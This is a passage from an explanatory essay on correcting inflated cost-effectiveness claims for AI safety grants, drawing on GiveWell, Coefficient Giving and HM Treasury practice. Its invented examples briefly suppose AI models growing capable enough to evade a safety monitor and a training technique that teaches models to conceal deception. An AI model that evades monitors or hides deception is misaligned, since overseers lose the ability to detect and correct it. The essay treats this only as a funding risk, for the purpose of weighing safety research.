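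The forecasts are also less independent than they look. Todd explains that AI progress sped up in 2024 and that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last. Many of Todd's estimates were halfway between the old trend and the new one. One wrong assumption can therefore produce many underestimates, and counting each as a separate case would exaggerate the evidence.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), which grades prominent public predictions, gives a different impression. It had settled five by August 2026, and only the prediction that AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad had come true. Three of the four misses came from heads of AI companies, which fits Todd's finding that company leaders were too optimistic. But the site selects the most attention-grabbing predictions, and five are far too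 few to estimate a success rate.

Faster AI progress can speed up safety research, but it also shortens the time in which the results can matter. Suppose a monitor takes two years to build and one to install, and six years from now AI models will be capable enough to evade it. It would be in use for the last three of those six years.

| | Monitor in use from | Models evade it from | Share of the period covered |
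|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan | Year 3 | Year 6 | 50% |
| AI advances twice as fast | Year 3 | Year 3 | 0% |
| AI advances twice as fast and building takes half as long | Year 2 | Year 3 | 33% |
| Everything happens twice as fast | Year 1.5 | Year 3 | 50% |

In this example, the project does better under faster AI than under the original plan only if research speeds up more than AI does. If installation still takes a year, the engineers would have to finish in six months instead of two years to cover the same share of the period. Projects that are ready sooner lose less, and they may become more valuable if faster progress also increases the danger.

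Forecasts of AI progress are therefore a reasonable class for estimating how much time a safety project has, but not for raising the estimate of its benefit. Even then, a funder needs to know the forecast's date. Todd had corrected the main mistakes by the end of 2025 and made more accurate forecasts afterwards, so shortening a newer forecast to allow for the old error could correct the same error twice.

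## How is a correction worked out for a particular claim?

In an invented example, a research group asks a foundation for $10 million to develop a way of training AI models not to deceive people. It claims the work will avert 100 microdooms, or 10 per $1 million. The group assumes that the programme will stay within budget, the technique will work as well as it did in early tests, every large AI company will adopt it, and nobody else would have developed it.

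### Correcting one factor at a time

The foundation doubts all four assumptions. It expects costs to run 30% over budget and the effect to halve when someone else tests the technique. It gives companies a one-in-three chance of adopting the technique, and thinks other researchers would have achieved half the benefit anyway.

| Correction | Microdooms averted | Cost | Microdooms per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
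| Original claim | 100 | $10 million | 10 |
| Costs run 30% over | 100 | $13 million | 7.7 |
| Half the effect on re-testing | 50 | $13 million | 3.8 |
| One chance in three of adoption | 16.7 | $13 million | 1.3 |
| Half of it done anyway | 8.3 | $13 million | 0.64 |

The correction factor is 0.064, or about 1/16. Each guess behind it has some precedent. On average, roads cost 24% more than forecast and railways 40% more. Effects in the social and behavioural sciences have roughly halved when re-tested, and American cities kept 27% of the nudges they had tested. GiveWell now thinks that about 45% of the Nigerian children in its vitamin A programme would have got the supplements anyway. Other comparisons would give a different factor.

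The last two factors may also be linked, because companies may be most willing to adopt techniques they were already close to inventing. If other researchers would have achieved 80% of the benefit anyway in cases where companies adopt the technique, the last factor is 0.2 instead of 0.5, and the result falls to 0.26.

The 0.64 is also an average of two outcomes, and the programme will almost certainly not produce it. There is a two-in-three chance that nobody adopts the technique and the programme averts nothing, and a one-in-three chance that it averts about 1.9 microdooms per $1 million.

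### Shrinking the claim instead

The foundation could leave the four assumptions alone and shrink the original claim towards the typical cost-effectiveness of safety projects. Because the claim comes from multiplying several guesses, the calculation works better on a logarithmic scale, which measures distance in factors of ten.

Suppose the foundation believes that the median safety project averts 1 microdoom per $1 million. Real projects have a spread (standard deviation) of half an order of magnitude around that figure, a factor of about three. The errors in claims have a spread of one order, a factor of ten. The shrinkage formula then gives:

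> weight on the claim = 1/(1 + (1/0.5)²) = 0.2
>
> corrected median = 1 × (10/1)^0.2 ≈ 1.6

Shrinkage doesn't remove an optimistic bias, so a foundation that wants to use both methods should correct the factors first and then shrink the result. Shrinking 0.64 with the same weight raises it to about 0.9.

The estimate increases because 0.64 is below the median project, and a noisy estimate below the median is more likely to be too low than too high. In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, Russell (2022) uses the same mathematics to reach a more surprising conclusion, that someone who knows their judgements of tiny probabilities are unreliable should mark down the offer of a mugger who seems unusually honest and mark up the offer of one who seems unusually dishonest.

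### Median or mean?

The 1.6 and the 0.9 are medians, so the true value is as likely to be above them as below. A funder who wants to do as much good as possible needs the mean, which is higher because the uncertainty is on a logarithmic scale. A project with ten times the median value raises the mean far more than one with a tenth of the median value lowers it.

After shrinkage, the remaining spread is about 0.45 orders of magnitude, or 1.03 in natural logarithms. For a distribution that is normal on a logarithmic scale:

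> mean = median × e^(1.03²/2) ≈ 1.7 × median

The original claim therefore shrinks to a median of 1.6 and a mean of 2.7, and the corrected claim to a median of 0.9 and a mean of 1.55. These figures describe how good a bet the programme is before anyone knows whether companies will adopt the technique. They can't describe the final outcome, because that could be zero if no company adopts it, and a logarithmic scale has no zero.

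If the foundation backed 100 programmes with a median of 1.6 and this spread, about 70 of them would fall below the mean, and the best ten would provide about 40% of the total value. A forecast of the portfolio's total value based on the median would be about 40% too low.

Some funders look for such rare successes. Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving* compares a $1 million grant that will certainly prevent 500 deaths with one that has a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 and otherwise achieves nothing. Coefficient Giving considers them equally promising, although the median result of the second is zero. In 2016, when it was called Open Philanthropy, it said it would consider funding work that was more than 90% likely to fail. One success was its early support for David Baker's work on designing proteins with AI, which helped Baker win a Nobel Prize in 2024. Its grants for genetic technology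 against malaria have advanced the science but have not yet saved lives.

Means are easier to exaggerate than medians because they depend on outcomes too rare to have been observed often. If the true chance of preventing 5,000 deaths is 2% instead of 10%, the grant prevents an average of 100 deaths instead of 500. A funder could make 20 such grants without noticing the difference, since all 20 would fail 67% of the time if the chance were 2% and 12% of the time if it were 10%. The assumed spread matters just as much. Doubling the remaining spread in the example would raise the mean from 1.7 to 8.3 times the median, enough to undo most of a severe correction.

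Raw claims can also be too high on average even when forecasters are unbiased on a logarithmic scale. For example, if one claim is a tenth of the true value, one is correct and one is ten times the true value, their average is 3.7 times the true value. Russell makes the same point about estimates of very small probabilities.

### Counting the same error twice

Suppose the research group's figure of 100 microdooms already allowed for a 50% chance of adoption. The foundation should then replace that 50% with its own estimate of one in three, which means multiplying by two thirds instead of one third. The corrected figure would be 1.3 instead of 0.64. The foundation can find out about such an allowance only if the group lists what its claim includes.

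British transport planners face the same problem with costs. *TAG Unit A1.2 Scheme Costs*, part of the government's guidance on transport projects, requires a basic cost estimate with no allowance for risk or optimism, so that officials don't add their standard uplift to a figure that planners have already raised to allow for them.

HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026) applies the same principle to risks that planners have already dealt with. A £100 million engineering project starts with an uplift of 66%, or £66 million. If the planners spend £10 million to prevent a risk that would have cost £30 million, the uplift falls by £30 million to £36 million, because it no longer needs to cover that risk.

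Fear of double counting can also make a correction too small. According to an LSE blog post, the estimate for the main construction work on HS2, a British high-speed railway, rose from £5.8 billion to £10.7 billion by 2020. That 85% increase is well above the highest standard uplift for civil engineering.

Shrinkage can duplicate a factor-by-factor correction too. If the foundation shrank the original claim to 1.6 and then multiplied by 1/16, it would get 0.1 instead of 0.9. Whether this is a mistake depends on where the typical figure of 1 microdoom came from. If it describes what safety projects actually achieve, it already reflects their overruns and failures, and multiplying by 1/16 counts them twice. If it is the median of what safety projects *claim*, it contains the same optimism as the new proposal, and 0.1 is the right answer. No record of microdooms averted exists, so a funder who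 takes the typical figure from published estimates is probably using a median of claims.

### How GiveWell corrects its estimates

GiveWell makes most of its corrections to the individual numbers in its models. The best-known is for deworming. A trial in Kenya found that treating children for parasitic worms raised their adult incomes by about 10%, and GiveWell multiplies this effect by 0.13. GiveWell's *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* gives two reasons: nobody has replicated the result elsewhere, and the gain looks implausibly large next to the trial's modest effects on things like years of schooling.

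The 0.13 is itself a form of shrinkage. According to *GiveWell’s updated estimate of deworming and decay*, GiveWell would have expected an effect of about 1% before seeing the trial, and the trial raised its best guess only to 1.4%. That gives the trial a weight of roughly 4%. By contrast, GiveWell takes the trials of seasonal malaria medicine almost at face value, because they were well run and their results agreed. An advocate of AI safety who used 0.13 as a general discount for uncertainty would be ignoring the reasoning that produced it.

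GiveWell also adjusts for displaced funding, which is money that another funder would have spent on the same programme. GiveWell's *The fungibility question* (2024) estimates a 20% chance that one of the two largest malaria funders would pay for the medicine in Sokoto, a Nigerian state, if GiveWell did not. It estimates a 65% chance in Togo. This difference is one important reason GiveWell rated the programme at about 30 times its cash benchmark in Sokoto and 11 times in Togo.

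The other funder can spend displaced money on something else. GiveWell estimated that the Global Fund, one of the two malaria funders, would do about 14% as much good with it. Including that benefit raises the share of its value that the programme keeps from 80% to about 83% in Sokoto, and from 35% to about 44% in Togo.

When the foundation halved the invented programme's benefit, it assumed that the other researchers' time would be worthless once they no longer had to develop the technique. If they moved to safety work half as valuable, the last factor would be 0.75, and the corrected figure would be 0.96 instead of 0.64. Specialists are especially likely to stay in their own field, so displaced work in AI safety may keep more of its value than displaced money in global health.

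When a reader asked where the 20% and the 65% came from, GiveWell replied that they were "necessarily subjective guesses". It has occasionally checked such guesses by finding out how often other funders paid for programmes it had turned down.

Noah Haber, a winner of GiveWell's contest for criticism of its work, proposed a popular alternative, which is to simulate the uncertainty in each estimate and rank programmes by a low result, such as the 20th percentile. GiveWell rejected this, saying that its inputs already reflect its doubts, so the rule would penalise uncertain programmes twice. In the invented example, the shrunken claim has a mean of 2.7 microdooms averted per $1 million and a 20th percentile of 0.67. Haber's rule would rank it below a project certain to avert 1 microdoom for the same money, even though it does 2.7 times as much good on average.

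Uncertainty can still count against a programme in other ways. Devex's *GiveWell drops four deworming programs* reports that GiveWell removed deworming charities from its list of top charities because their impact was too uncertain, even though it estimated that they were highly cost-effective.

Corrections can add errors. GiveWell reduced the estimated value of bed nets by 59% in Chad to allow for mosquitoes' resistance to insecticide, but by only 14% in neighbouring Nigeria. It later concluded that most of this difference was probably noise in the underlying tests, and that it might have steered money away from Chad by mistake. GiveWell also admits it can't tell whether its deworming correction is too large or too small, because nobody observes the true effect.

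### When does a correction change a decision?

A uniform correction doesn't change which projects a foundation should fund if it has already decided to spend its whole budget on AI safety, because the projects stay in the same order. The order can change when projects need different corrections. Suppose a second group claims only 4 microdooms per $1 million, but companies have already installed its technique, so its claim needs no correction for adoption. After the same corrections for cost, effect and what others would have done, its figure is 0.77, which is higher than the corrected figure for the programme that claimed 10.

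Even a uniform correction can change comparisons with other causes. If a pandemic project averts 1 microdoom per $1 million after its own corrections, the AI programme looks ten times better before its estimate is corrected and somewhat worse afterwards. The comparison is fair only if both estimates are corrected.

Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2026* (2025) describes a real comparison of this kind, in which its researchers and GiveWell's evaluated samples of each other's grants. They nearly agreed about GiveWell's grants, but Coefficient Giving valued its own at roughly three times GiveWell's estimate. Coefficient Giving gave both views equal weight and raised its conversion factor between the two systems from 1.18 to 1.6. Together with a change in how it counted health benefits, this made GiveWell's recommendations look 44% better, and Coefficient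 Giving cited the analysis as a strong reason to give more. It also chose to be slightly more generous than the calculation suggested, because it suspected that it favoured its own work.

A funder can find out in advance whether a correction matters by calculating a switching value, the value at which an assumption would reverse the decision. In one of HM Treasury's examples, a project with an initial cost of £2 million remains worthwhile until that cost reaches £2.58 million, an increase of 29%. The average overrun for roads, 24%, would not change the decision, but the average for railways, 40%, would.

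If the foundation requires at least 0.5 microdooms per $1 million, its programme passes as long as the chance of adoption is above 26%. The foundation estimates that chance at 33%, so further research on adoption could easily change its decision. A more precise cost estimate would matter less, since the programme would still pass with a cost overrun of 60%.

### Claims that survive any correction

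A claim about preventing extinction can be so large that the programme still ranks first after correction. A health charity that saves a life for $5,000 saves 200 lives per $1 million, while a microdoom is worth 8,000 lives, counting only people alive today. On these figures, the invented programme is 400 times as cost-effective as the charity before the correction and 26 times as cost-effective after it. Only a correction factor smaller than 1/400 would reverse the ranking. Russell accepts the general point, because the discount for error in his model is always finite and a large enough promised benefit always outweighs it.

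Still, shrinkage reduces extreme claims much more than a flat cut does, as it did in Karnofsky's example. If the group claimed 5,000 microdooms per $1 million, multiplying it by 1/16 would leave more than 300, while shrinkage with a weight of 0.2 would leave a median of 5.5. Shrinkage reduces extreme claims even more if errors grow with the claim. If the typical error always equals the claim's distance from the median project in orders of magnitude, a claim of 10 shrinks to 1.6, a claim of 100 to 1.3 and a claim of 10,000 to less than 1.2.

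But even 1 microdoom per $1 million is worth 40 times as much as the health charity. If the foundation assumes that the median safety project achieves that much, a proposal with no evidence would beat the charity. The comparison therefore depends mainly on this assumption about the whole field, which correcting one group's claim can't test.

### Will applicants inflate their claims?

If a foundation announces that it multiplies every claim by 1/16, a group that wants credit for 10 microdooms per $1 million can claim 160. An honest group that claims 10 gets credit for about 0.6. The foundation might then notice that claims have become even less accurate and choose a smaller factor, which would give honest groups even less credit.

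In GiveWell's 2011 post on expected value, Karnofsky warned that if donors reward the highest estimate regardless of its quality, charities have a strong incentive to advertise ambitious programmes and conceal details that might reveal poor results. A group that publishes disappointing test results can then lose funding to one that never ran a test.

Shrinkage makes exaggeration less rewarding. With a weight of 0.2, a group has to multiply its claim by 32 to double its corrected figure. To get credit for a median of 10 microdooms per $1 million, a $10 million programme would have to claim a million microdooms, meaning that it would prevent an otherwise certain catastrophe. But a group that exaggerates still ranks above an equally good group that doesn't.

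A better defence is to use numbers that applicants cannot choose. The foundation can ask for the plan, the test results and the budget, and make its own estimates of adoption and of what others would have done. It can also keep a record of each group's past forecasts and use it to correct the group's next claim, as HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026) recommends for public bodies. New groups have no record, so the foundation would have to rely on the average for similar applicants.

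### Projects that do harm

A correction factor can't fix the estimate for a project that makes matters worse, and it can even hide the harm. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the training technique teaches models to conceal deception instead of avoiding it, and that this would add 100 microdooms. The expected harm is 10 microdooms. A group that subtracted this from its claimed benefit of 100 would report a net benefit of 90, or 9 per $1 million. Multiplying by 1/16 would still leave a positive figure, about 0.6 per $1 million.

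However, the foundation's four corrections apply only to the benefit and the cost, so they are no reason to reduce the harm. The foundation should first correct the benefit to 8.3 microdooms and then subtract the full harm of 10 microdooms. The result is −1.7 microdooms for $13 million, so the foundation would be paying to increase the risk. The switching value, at which the benefit and the harm cancel out, is a chance of harm of about one in twelve.

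Harm needs a separate estimate that accounts for the conditions it depends on. If the harm also required companies to adopt the technique, using the full 10 microdooms would be wrong. With the same one-in-three chance of adoption, the expected harm would be 3.3 microdooms, and the programme would still be worth funding only if the foundation accepted 0.38 per $1 million.

Shrinkage on a logarithmic scale can't account for the possibility that a project does more harm than good, because that scale can't represent negative values. Coefficient Giving considers how much damage a project could do if it were badly misguided, and looks for projects whose worst case is acceptable. This check is less precise than a calculation, but it takes possible harm into account.

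### Paying in stages and keeping a record

The foundation can spend the money in stages instead of committing it all on a corrected guess. Suppose it first pays $3 million for a trial that will reveal whether companies would adopt the technique, and spends the remaining $10 million only if they would. There is a two-in-three chance that it stops after the trial, so its expected cost falls from $13 million to $6.3 million. The expected benefit is still 8.3 microdooms, so the benefit per $1 million doubles from 0.64 to 1.3.

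Real trials are less reliable. If this one gives the right answer 80% of the time, the foundation will sometimes abandon a useful technique or continue with a useless one. The average cost is then $7 million and the figure is 0.95, still about 50% better than paying for everything at once. The calculation leaves out any delay between stages and the difficulty of hiring researchers who might lose their jobs after the trial. Coefficient Giving sometimes makes multi-year grants so that organisations can hire with confidence, which is a reason to use few stages.

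Before the first payment, the foundation should write down its forecasts and decide how to check them.

| Assumption | Forecast | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $13 million | Final accounts, including companies' staff time |
| Effect | Half of the early result | A separate team repeats the tests on newer models |
| Adoption | One chance in three | Independent interviews at companies two years later |
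| Done anyway | Half | Progress by similar groups that the foundation turned down |

Applicants should record forecasts too. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, an honest forecast has the best expected score. A group that believes adoption has a 30% chance can expect a score of 0.21 if it says so and 0.30 if it claims 60%. This incentive is weak if a $10 million grant depends on the exaggeration and nobody looks at the score when the group applies again.

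The result of one grant is little evidence of whether a one-in-three forecast was accurate, so the foundation needs to combine results from many grants. Morgan Davis, writing for Open Philanthropy, adds that a funder looking for rare successes gains less from holding each grantee to account, because it expects many good bets to fail. If twenty such grants all failed, when the foundation had forecast about seven successes, that would be strong evidence of optimism.

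The checks have to begin early and involve people outside the project. GiveWell recorded no forecasts for its early grants supporting India's deworming programme and did not pay for surveys of coverage before the work started. Government figures later showed coverage rising from about 55% to 80%. Crediting the charity it funded with the whole increase would have put the grants' cost-effectiveness at 25 times the benchmark. GiveWell's best estimate was eight times, after allowing for doubtful data and for improvements that might have happened anyway. Surveys supported by the charity found large falls in worm infections, while a government agency's surveys found much smaller ones, and GiveWell could not tell which to believe.
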